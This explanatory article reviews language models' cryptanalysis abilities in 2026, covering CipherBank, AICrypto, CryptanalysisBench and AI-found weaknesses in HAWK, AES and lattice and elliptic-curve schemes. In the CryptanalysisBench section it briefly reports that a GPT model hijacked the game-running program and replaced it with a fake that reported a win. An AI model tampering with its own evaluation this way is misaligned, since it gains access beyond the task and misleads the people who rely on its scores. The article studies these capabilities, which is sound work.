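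The early version, o1-preview, noticed that each enciphered word was exactly twice as long as the real one, and guessed that every pair of letters stood for a single letter. OY would then mean T. The model numbered the alphabet from A = 1 to Z = 26, which makes O 15, Y 25 and T 20. Adding 15 and 25 gives 40, which is too high, and subtracting gives 10, which is J. Then it noticed that T is five places after O and five places before Y, so T is their average. F and J average to H, and the rest of the first word fits too:

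| Pair | OY | FJ | DN | IS | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 15, 25 | 6, 10 | 4, 14 | 9, 19 | 4, 18 |
| Average | 20 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Letter | T | H | I | N | K |

All 15 pairs in the example follow this rule. The second message decodes to "There are three R's in strawberry", a joke about a counting question that language models often got wrong at the time.

The model miscounted letters as it worked. It first counted 18 in "Think step by step", which has 15. Later it put the last word of the message at 22 letters and looked for an 11-letter answer, until it numbered the letters one at a time and found 20. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split the same message at its spaces and replied with a request for more rules.

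A wrong rule would be very unlikely to fit 15 letters by luck, so o1-preview had almost certainly found the right one. It couldn't have solved the message by memorising which pair stood for which letter, because different pairs can stand for the same letter. T, for example, is OY in one place and QW, NZ or SU in others. Turing had likened a cipher's method to a law of physics. Unlike the bombe, which could never find a cipher's method, o1-preview found this one, though it was very simple and the user had supplied a solved message to work from.

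The cipher is also closer to a puzzle than to a serious attempt at secrecy, because it has no key and anyone who knows the method can read every message. OpenAI showed a single attempt at an example it had picked for a product launch, which is too little to estimate how often the model would fail.

### Why GPT-4 found probable sentences easier

Shift ciphers can be used to test whether a model is following a rule or guessing a sentence. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 messages enciphered with a shift of 13. It decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Someone working letter by letter would do equally well on both, because N always becomes A.

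McCoy and colleagues trace the difference to the way developers train language models. A model that has learnt to predict text has a good idea of which sentences are likely, and this affects its answer whenever it is unsure of the decoding. By Bayes' rule,

P(message | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | message) × P(message)

For a solver that handles the cipher perfectly, P(ciphertext | message) is zero for every wrong message, so the probability of each message doesn't affect the answer. If the solver makes mistakes with the cipher, several messages remain possible, and it is more likely to choose a natural-sounding one.

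In one test, the correct answer included the words "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differs by one letter. Suppose the model's uncertain reading of the letters favoured "chanted" by 10 to 1, but its knowledge of English favoured "changed" by 100 to 1. Together they would favour "changed" by 10 to 1.

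GPT-4's success also depended on the size of the shift. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% with any other shift. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people use 13 to hide spoilers in online forums. A shift of 12 is no harder to undo than 13, but it is less than a hundredth as common in internet text. With rarer shifts, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message, as when it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

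A person who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 12, so anyone who tested GPT-4 only on 13 would probably have credited it with a skill it didn't have. McCoy and colleagues did not claim that the model couldn't undo the other shifts. They used the simplest prompts, and noted that asking a model to work in steps can improve its accuracy a good deal.

OpenAI's o1, which was trained to work in steps, did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, and found that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on probable messages, but worse with 12 on improbable ones. It also wrote more working for improbable messages.

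These results are now mostly of historical interest. A model that can write and run programs doesn't have to decode the letters itself. It can write a short program that shifts the letters back, which works equally well on any text. McCoy and colleagues had suggested running code as a possible remedy.

### Older ciphers and planted mistakes

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, tested models on a wider range of simple ciphers. They enciphered 262 short texts with nine methods, which made 2,358 problems. Many of the texts contained names, dates or passport numbers. Each problem came with three solved examples, and an answer counted only if every character was right. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45% of the problems, and o1 solved 41%. Their scores on six of the methods show how little these averages reveal:

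| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | 83% | 60% |
| Reversed alphabet (A becomes Z) | 75% | 79% |
| Text written backwards | 64% | 15% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 7% | 32% |
| Averaged pairs, as in the o1 announcement | 5% | 50% |
| Vigenère cipher | 2% | 7% |

The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword, and cryptanalysts had learned to break it by the end of the nineteenth century. Writing a text backwards is among the easiest methods in the set, yet o1 decoded reversed text less often than it decoded the averaging cipher that OpenAI had chosen to demonstrate.

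A single wrong character makes an answer count as wrong, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model failed to find the method. With texts averaging 134 characters, a solver that used the right method but got one character in 200 wrong would solve only about half of them without error. o1 may therefore have been much better at working out the averaging cipher than its 50% score suggests.

Li and colleagues told some models which cipher method had been used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, then scored 32 percentage points higher, so it must often have failed to find the method unaided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5 points, which suggests that it had more trouble applying the method than finding it. Models also tended to decode part of a text and guess the rest, sometimes replacing a word with a synonym. When Li and colleagues altered 40 of the most predictable texts to make guessing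 harder, Claude's score on them fell from 59% to 25%.

Modern cryptography needs other skills. In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on several of these skills separately, using 135 multiple-choice questions, 30 proofs and 150 challenges from hacking contests. In a typical challenge, the contestant receives a program with a weakness in its encryption, along with some of the program's output, and has to recover a hidden piece of text. Each model had three attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 actions per attempt, such as creating a file or running a command.

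One challenge encrypts the same message twice with RSA, using the same large modulus but raising the message to two different powers, 71 and 101. This lets an eavesdropper recover the message without finding the prime factors of the modulus, as a small example with the modulus 85 and the powers 3 and 5 shows. If the message is 3, its cube is 27, and its fifth power is 243, which leaves a remainder of 73 when divided by 85. The eavesdropper sees 27 and 73. She squares 27 to get the message's sixth power, 729, which leaves a remainder of 49. The sixth power is also the fifth power times the message, so the message must be the number that leaves 49 when multiplied by 73 and divided by 85, which is 3. A computer can do the same calculation quickly with numbers hundreds of digits long.

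The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 234.8 points out of 300, and human experts scored 267.0. The strongest models beat the experts on the multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI's o3 made only 3 mistakes, and came close to them on the proofs, but did much worse on the contest challenges. A model could therefore answer most textbook questions about cryptography correctly and still be mediocre at breaking codes.

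Contest solvers also have an artificial advantage because they know that somebody has planted a weakness, whereas an analyst studying a proposed standard does not know whether one exists.

### Real designs and a game to win

CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026, uses 191 real designs instead of schemes with planted weaknesses. Nearly all were entries in four competitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held to choose new standards. They include ciphers, digital signatures, methods of agreeing on a key, and hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. The designers meant all of them to be secure, and experts missed some of the flaws for years.

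The schemes fall into two tiers. Tier 1 has 49 schemes for which someone has already published a practical attack. Tier 2 has 142 for which Fluri and colleagues found no attack fast enough to use. A short attack would break few of these schemes at full strength, so Tier 2 also includes weakened versions with fewer rounds, shorter keys or other reduced settings. Fluri and colleagues aimed for versions at three levels of difficulty, which would take about 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60, and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break.

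To get credit, a model has to win a security game against a program that holds the secrets. It works like this:

1. The model reads the scheme's source code and picks a game. It might try to recover a key, forge a message, find two files with the same fingerprint, or tell which of two messages the program has encrypted.
2. It sends the program whatever questions the game allows and writes a script that carries out an attack. In the main tests it had two hours for this.
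3. The checking software runs the script against new secrets, without any help from the model.

A script that recovers a key has plainly succeeded, but one that has to choose between two messages will be right half the time by guessing. Fluri and colleagues therefore ran such scripts 20 times and required at least 17 wins. There are 1,140 ways to win exactly 17 games out of 20, 190 ways to win 18, 20 ways to win 19 and one way to win them all. The chance that a guesser passes is

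(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2^20 = 1,351 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.13%.

The rule can also reject genuine attacks. A script that picked the right message 75% of the time would reveal a serious weakness in a cipher, but it would reach the required 17 wins in less than a quarter of tests.

This kind of checking needs no human judge, but it relies on the software around the game. In an early version of the benchmark, one of OpenAI's GPT models took control of the program that ran the game and replaced it with a fake that reported a win, which the checker accepted.

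### What the models broke, and what stopped them

Fluri and colleagues tested five models, with two attempts at each task, and counted a scheme as broken if either attempt worked. The last column of this table leaves out wins that came from coding mistakes or from the way the researchers had weakened a scheme:

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version (of 142) | Easiest Tier 2 versions broken by cryptanalysis |
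|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 (65%) | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 (73%) | 37 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 (76%) | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (76%) | 31 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 (86%) | 61 | 38 |

Successive Claude Sonnet models improved rapidly. Sonnet 4.5 broke 9 of the Tier 1 schemes, Sonnet 4.6 broke 34 and Sonnet 5 broke 37. The table omits GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work, so their missing scores don't imply a lack of ability.

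All five models broke the same 24 schemes in Tier 1, whose weaknesses are visible in the source code. Several of these schemes attach a tag to a message so that the recipient can detect changes, but compute the tag without recording where one part of the message ends and the next begins. A tag for "pay 10" followed by "0" is then also valid for "pay 100" followed by nothing. In the hash function Khichidi-1, one step reduces everything to 32 bits, which allows only about 4 billion values. Among about 77,000 random files, there is an even chance that two match at that step.

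Most of the failures happened after a model had found the right weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to break three schemes because it tried to recover the whole key when a forged message would have been enough. GLM-5.2 often handed its equations to general-purpose solving software, which ran out of time. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly named the intended attack and then submitted a placeholder.

Fluri and colleagues found that Mythos 5 broke more schemes when it had sixteen hours per task instead of two. It broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42, and 75 Tier 2 schemes, up from 61. Counting each version of a scheme as a task, it solved 57 Tier 2 tasks that it had failed before. In about 49 of these, it had already found the weakness during the shorter attempt. One of the newly broken Tier 1 schemes was SIKE, a key-agreement method that reached the fourth round of its competition before two mathematicians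 broke it. Mythos 5 needed 8.9 hours to implement their attack.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who co-designed two of the 191 schemes, Twofish and Skein, thought the findings were worth watching. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he calls them early results and mentions them alongside the weaknesses that Anthropic's model found in the signature scheme HAWK and in reduced-round AES.

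### Four kinds of win

A script can win a security game for reasons that have little to do with the cipher's design. Fluri and colleagues therefore read the records of the successful attempts and sorted the Tier 2 wins into four kinds:

- **Design flaws.** The scheme is insecure even if a programmer implements it exactly as its designers intended.
- **Vague specifications.** The designers left something open, and a programmer can follow their instructions faithfully and still produce an insecure program.
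- **Coding errors.** The published program contradicts its own specification, so a corrected program would resist the attack.
- **Scaling artefacts.** The researchers introduced the weakness by accident when they made an easier version of the scheme.

The five models together broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength. Two of the schemes had design flaws, two had vague specifications and ten had coding errors.

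SpoC, one of the two with a design flaw, encrypts messages and protects them from tampering. Its 128-bit version normally scrambles its internal data at the start, but it skips this step when there is nothing to encrypt or protect. An attacker can request one encryption of an empty message and one of a single block of text, then combine the results to learn all of the internal data as it stands after one scrambling step. That step is reversible, so the attacker can undo it and read the key. Trying every key would take up to 2^128 operations, but this attack needs only those two encryptions. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found it independently. Previously published attacks worked only on weakened versions or needed a great deal of data, so the models can't simply have copied a known break.

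KINDI, a method of agreeing on keys, had the other design flaw. In many such methods, the recipient guards against tampering by decrypting the ciphertext, encrypting the result again and checking that it matches the original ciphertext. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and published a proof that it was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. The proof is wrong, since a slightly altered ciphertext can still lead to the same key. Whether it does depends on the recipient's secret. Mythos 5 found this mistake and exploited it by sending altered ciphertexts, observing which ones still worked and recovering the secret from the pattern.

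LIMA's vague specification leaves it open to attack. Its rules for reading a ciphertext don't require the program to reject unusual ways of writing the same number. In the security game, an attacker may not ask for the decryption of the target ciphertext, but can rewrite one of its numbers in an equivalent form, submit the result as a different ciphertext and receive the original message. All five models found this attack.

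One coding error is in the published program for the hash function Twister. The program confuses bits with larger units and therefore skips parts of the input, so files that differ only in those parts get the same fingerprint. The script used to weaken Twister also introduced a scaling artefact. It shortened a loop, so the later parts of a file no longer affected the result.

The kind of win matters most for the harder versions. Eight or nine of each model's wins were scaling artefacts, mostly on the easiest versions. After Fluri and colleagues excluded these and the coding errors, Mythos 5 had broken about eight of the hardest weakened versions by cryptanalysis, and each of the other models about one.

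### Recalling an attack or working it out

About 78% of each model's Tier 1 wins exploited the design of the scheme, but the model could have remembered these attacks rather than devised them. Every Tier 1 scheme has a published attack, and most are old enough to be in a model's training text.

Some models clearly remembered FEAL-4, a cipher that textbooks use to teach differential cryptanalysis. Opus 4.8 recognised it from the source code and called it "famously broken", and Mythos 5 named the useful difference before writing any code. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 didn't mention the known attack. They translated the cipher into equations and had a solving program find the key. Sonnet 5 recalled the textbook attack but also chose the equations, so knowing a published method doesn't mean that a model will use it.

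In most other cases, the written records can't show whether a model derived its attack or remembered it, partly because the instructions told the models to work from first principles and not to recall solutions. While attacking a scheme called Triad, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist" but that it had to start from first principles. A model may respond to such an instruction by presenting a remembered attack as new. Even if the instruction were removed, a model could still reproduce something from its training text without naming it.

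Fluri and colleagues ran Tier 1 again with a description of the published attack among the files, to test how much knowing the attack helped. Opus 4.8 broke 45 schemes, up from 36, but Sonnet 5 broke only three more and Mythos 5 only two more. The models didn't open the description in nearly half of the tasks they solved. Sonnet 5 mistook one description for a leaked solution, decided not to use it and broke the scheme anyway.

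The description could also make a model do worse. Without it, Sonnet 5 forged a signature for the scheme pqsigrm in seconds. With it, the model attempted the published attack, which needs about 4,000 questions and a lot of algebra, and ran out of time. No model broke SIKE within two hours, even when given the attack. For the strongest models, knowing the published attack seldom determined whether they succeeded. They still had to turn it into a working program, which takes real ability but isn't the same as discovering the attack.

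The cleanest way to test whether a model can discover an attack is to use one published after its training text ends. Such a test became possible in May 2026, when Alex Biryukov and colleagues published a new attack on the function at the core of AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean competition. The models' developers all state that the training text ends in January 2026 or earlier.

The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many different public values. Each public value gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the problem is harder with fewer values. The method that Biryukov's team regarded as its main contribution keeps the secret as a single unknown and reduces the problem to one equation in that unknown. This takes under a minute with 127 public values, about an hour with 15, and about 33 hours with 11.

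Fluri and colleagues gave six models the same problem with different numbers of public values:

| Public values allowed | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|
| About 256 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 150 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 25 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

No model reproduced the new method. All the successful ones used simpler algebra, treating each bit of the secret as a separate unknown and collecting enough equations to solve for them. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 improved on this by combining equations in pairs so that the secret cancelled out, which reduced the number of public values they needed to about 24. Biryukov's team had not used this trick, and their own simple version needed about 109.

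The successes with 25 public values are good evidence that the two models worked something out for themselves. Their failures with 15 suggest a limit, since the published method would have succeeded in about an hour. But this evidence comes from only one scheme, and the results are erratic. Mythos 5 succeeded with 150 public values and failed with more, which should have been easier. Success depended largely on whether a model wrote its own compact solver or relied on a general mathematics package that ran out of memory.

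Fluri and colleagues also argue that if a model had seen the new paper, the paper's distinctive method would have appeared in the attempts. This is weaker evidence than the training dates, because the models failed to carry out the published attack on SIKE even when they had a copy of it.

### What a score measures

A CryptanalysisBench score is the share of schemes for which a model produced a winning script, given a certain number of hours and a certain computer. It reflects the model's knowledge of published attacks, ability to spot weaknesses in code, programming skill and judgment about which game to play. Mythos 5 gained five wins in Tier 1 from having more time, and Opus 4.8 gained nine from having access to the attacks, with no change to either model.

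Models broke fourteen previously unbroken schemes at full strength, but only the breaks of SpoC and KINDI clearly count as discoveries in cryptography. The coding errors in the other programs still matter to anyone running them, since an attacker can exploit a coding error just as well as a design flaw. The fourteen wins are therefore strong evidence that models can find faults in cryptographic software, but much more limited evidence that they can defeat designs that look sound.

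Tier 2 percentages are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 142 schemes can be broken in practice. Some may have no practical weakness, in which case no person or machine could score 100%. A model that breaks 9% of the schemes at full strength may have broken nearly all of those that can be broken, or only a small share.

The benchmark can't score an attack that is too slow to run, though cryptanalysts regularly publish such attacks and treat them as progress. The best published attack on 29 of the 31 rounds of the cipher PRESENT takes about 2^79 operations, or roughly 19,000 years on a machine that performs a trillion a second. A model that halved that time would improve on the best published attack but still score zero, and people would have to check its mathematics.

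## Weaknesses AI found in modern cryptography in 2026

Cryptographers normally publish a new attack in full, so that others can check the reasoning or run the code. In 2026, AI companies announced several attacks their models had helped find, but disclosed much more about some than others. Anthropic released an attack on the signature scheme HAWK in July, and anyone with a computer can test it. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced together in December may matter much more, but neither company has explained them.

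### HAWK's hidden symmetry

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. The signer produces the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker who recovers the secret key can sign anything in the owner's name. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a large enough one. HAWK had reached the third round of a competition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

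HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The simplest example in two dimensions is the square grid of points with whole-number coordinates. Steps of (1, 0) and (0, 1) will take you to every point of this grid, and so will steps of (5, 3) and (3, 2). In a toy version of HAWK, the steps (5, 3) and (3, 2) are the secret key. The public key reveals only their lengths and the angle between them, in the form of three numbers:

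- 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 34
- 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 21
- 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13

The attacker has to find whole-number steps that produce 34, 21 and 13. This takes a minute or two with a pencil, but the same problem is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions.

Lattices also have symmetries. If you turn a square grid by 90 degrees, for example, every point lands where another point was. Mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether finding one efficiently was possible. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release, found one and built an attack on it.

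According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The company describes this as halving the key's strength, meaning that the exponent is roughly halved. HAWK's designers had provided HAWK-256 as a target for attackers, not for real use. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain the security their designers had claimed. Small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal, and the designers have since withdrawn it from the competition.

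Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, with mathematical software and a collection of published cryptography papers. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy considered the crucial idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's prices.

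This was harder than a hacking contest because nobody told the model where to look or that a flaw existed. The model also can't have recalled the finished attack from its training text, because experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without publishing one like it, though it built on their published results.

Anthropic released code that carries out the attack on HAWK-256 in a few hours, so a sceptic can check the result by generating a new key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, a month before publication.

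### Seven rounds of AES

Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a seven-round version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which sender and recipient share a key. The full version with 128-bit keys has ten rounds. NIST adopted AES in 2001, and cryptanalysts have studied it more than almost any other cipher.

This is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by using a large table. Suppose a message goes through two scrambling steps, each with its own 20-bit key. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^40 attempts. An attacker who has one message and its ciphertext can instead scramble the message with each of the 2^20 first keys and store the results in a table. The attacker then unscrambles the ciphertext with each second key and looks for the result in the table. The two passes together take only about 2^21 steps.

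AES doesn't divide so neatly, so attackers store a fingerprint of a partial calculation. At one stage of the best earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity when looking up the fingerprint. Mythos Preview designed a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, and named it the Möbius Bridge. As a much simpler example, if someone adds the same unknown number to 3, 7 and 12, the gaps between them are still 4 and 5, so an attacker who stores the gaps never has to guess the number. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other ways to save time. The resulting attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how one measures the running time.

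The attack is still far from practical, and it would break only a version of AES that nobody uses. The attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take about 1.3 trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The calculation then takes about 2^89 operations, or another 20 million years on a machine that performs a trillion a second.

Anthropic published the messages its researcher sent during the project, which show what the researcher contributed. Claude gave up at first, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher and that the researcher should choose another target. The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas, and made some progress on six rounds of the cipher.

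The researcher next suggested seven rounds, and then sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography. In them, the researcher told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to keep trying for something difficult. The model found the Möbius Bridge within a week, and had written about a billion tokens by the time it finished refining the attack. This project also cost about $100,000.

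The mathematical ideas were therefore the model's own, but it would have abandoned the problem if a person hadn't insisted. Its first attempt failed, and it confidently but wrongly explained why success was impossible. So a model's failure at a hard problem can be as poor a guide to its abilities as a single success.

Checking the result took much longer than finding it. Nobody can run an attack of this size, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking the reasoning behind it. They were not cryptographers, and they spent much of that time learning enough of the subject to follow the argument.

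### Why a working attack is better evidence

Anthropic also described an attack on LEA, an international standard cipher for small devices. It works on 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations, which is impractical. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 (about a billion) encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. In July, Anthropic was still working out some of the details, including why some keys are harder to recover than others. But it was more confident in this attack than in the one on AES, because it could test the program by picking a random key and checking that the program recovered it.

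Recovering a key is much stronger evidence that an attack is real than a reviewer's approval. Suppose that only one in twenty of the attacks a model proposes is real, so the odds against each one are 19 to 1. A reviewer reads the arguments and approves every real attack, but also one in ten of the false ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that an attack is real by ten, a weight of evidence of 10 decibans. This brings the odds to 10 to 19, so the attack is still more likely to be false than real. A program that contains no real attack has only a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing a random 128-bit key. Recovering the key therefore provides about 385 decibans, enough to overcome any reasonable doubt about the model that wrote the program.

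These numbers are invented, but cryptographers know the problem they illustrate. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who wrote about the HAWK and AES results the day after Anthropic released them, thinks checking results is now the bottleneck. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right. He also doubts that the speedup against AES means much in practice, since it is only theoretical. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the theorem that matters.

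Anthropic largely agrees that verification is the bottleneck. Its researchers spent most of their time on it and expect academic cryptographers to have the same difficulty soon. For outsiders, an attack on a weak cipher that anyone can run may therefore be better evidence of what a model can do than a deeper theoretical result that only a few people have had time to read.

### Top experts and known tools

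Anthropic concluded from the July results that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Green was also impressed, but his assessment was more mixed. He considered the attack on HAWK important because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, but he saw no fundamentally new mathematics in it. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had. He thought the AES result was much less interesting, a modest improvement on work from 2013.

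Green also found that, in his own research, a model would be very helpful up to a certain point in a problem and no help just beyond it. He said the models were getting noticeably further from month to month, and he urged people to stop dismissing them as autocomplete.

Whether Anthropic's claim is fair depends on what it means. If it means that the model produced something a leading cryptanalyst would be glad to publish, the HAWK result supports it. Much good cryptanalysis is the careful use of known tools, and a scheme is just as insecure when an old method breaks it. But a top expert also chooses problems, judges when to persist, and notices most of their own mistakes. In the AES project, the researcher had to choose the problem and judge when to persist, and the company didn't trust the result until people had spent a month on it.

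The HAWK result also depends partly on how much attention the scheme had received. Few people can attack a new lattice scheme, and their time is limited. A model that can read the literature and try ideas for 60 hours without a break has an advantage on any problem that specialists have not fully explored. Similarly, Anthropic expects to find dormant weaknesses in ciphers that have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

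In July, Green expected AI to have more success with public-key cryptography than with ciphers like AES. Designers make such ciphers messy so that an attacker has no structure to exploit. Public-key cryptography can't avoid structure, because the holder of the secret needs a shortcut that nobody else can find. Only a handful of known mathematical problems provide one. The next results to get wide attention were about public-key cryptography.

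### A quantum attack that works only at enormous sizes

On 30 November, Anthropic published several papers on lattices. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had used unreleased Claude models for the research. The papers caused more alarm than HAWK had because they concern the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards that people are adopting to protect against future quantum computers. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, is already used in common web browsers and the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

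Both standards use structured lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic rules. These rules make the schemes more efficient but also give an attacker something to exploit. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had previously ignored this structure. Anthropic's algorithm uses it, but needs a quantum computer to do so.

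The result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger. Earlier attacks take exponential time, so adding a fixed amount to the size of the lattice doubles the work. The new algorithm's work grows more slowly, roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured block. But a slowly growing cost can start from a very high level. The following table uses invented formulas to show the effect, 2^n for an old attack and n^(20 log₂ n) for a new one:

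| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^5,120 |

In this example, the new attack is much worse than the old one at n = 256, the value used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It becomes better somewhere between n = 2,048 and n = 4,096, and is far better at n = 65,536.

Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack on the real standards "galactic". Breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need much less work, and even those are far from practical. The stronger versions of the standards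 use more blocks but keep n at 256, and this kind of growth doesn't favour the new algorithm.

CIRG nonetheless took the result seriously. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. It advises continuing to adopt the standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat them all. Anthropic's conclusion was similarly restrained. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

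Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice scheme using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched. In the AES project, a model's first answer was that there was nothing to find, but it later found something. CIRG has therefore asked AI companies to disclose which systems their models attacked without success, what they tried and how much effort they made. Those records would also help people judge the models, because a list of successes is easier to interpret when the number of attempts is known.

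### The weaknesses announced in December

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Besides the threat from quantum computers, the NSA (2026) also cited AI companies' disclosure of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other US agencies the same day, the NSA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

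Neither document names a broken algorithm, although Matishak and Martin note that the accompanying guidance tells operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and suggests that larger versions of older systems, such as RSA with 3,072-bit numbers, may be adequate as a stopgap. At that point it wasn't clear whether the agencies had the lattice papers in mind.

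Anthropic and OpenAI answered that question three days later in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company, working separately, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on while they were testing unreleased models. The mathematics itself is at fault, so an update can't correct the flaws as it could a programming mistake. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

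On 3 December, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected several reactions from outsiders, who had already begun to guess at the weaknesses. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from what the guidance allowed and forbade that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a confidential briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

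On 7 December, the New York Times reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Its sources said that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November, according to Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026). Slashdot's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), adds that the flaw affects one version of the system and can be exploited without a quantum computer. The joint statement names no algorithm, so the claim that the flaw is in elliptic-curve cryptography comes from the newspaper's sources and from inferences like Valsorda's.

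Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a curve whose points can be added, with any two giving another point on the curve. Alice and Bob agree on a starting point. Alice chooses a secret number, adds up that many copies of the point, and publishes the total. A toy version uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with the arithmetic wrapping round at 17. If the starting point is (5, 1) and Alice's secret number is 7, the total is (0, 6). An eavesdropper can recover the 7 by trying each number, since there are only 19 possible totals, but a 256-bit curve has about 2^256. Alice can still compute her total quickly on the larger curve by repeated doubling, while the best published attack on a well-chosen curve of that size takes about 2^128 operations.

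### What outsiders can't judge

The most important missing fact is how much computation the attack needs. A thousandfold reduction would still leave a 256-bit curve far too hard to break, whereas an attack of 2^60 operations would let a well-equipped attacker read private messages and steal cryptocurrency. Cryptographers would call either a weakness. The official advice to hurry without panicking could fit an attack that still needs too much computation but is likely to improve, or a practical one known only to a few people who can keep a secret.

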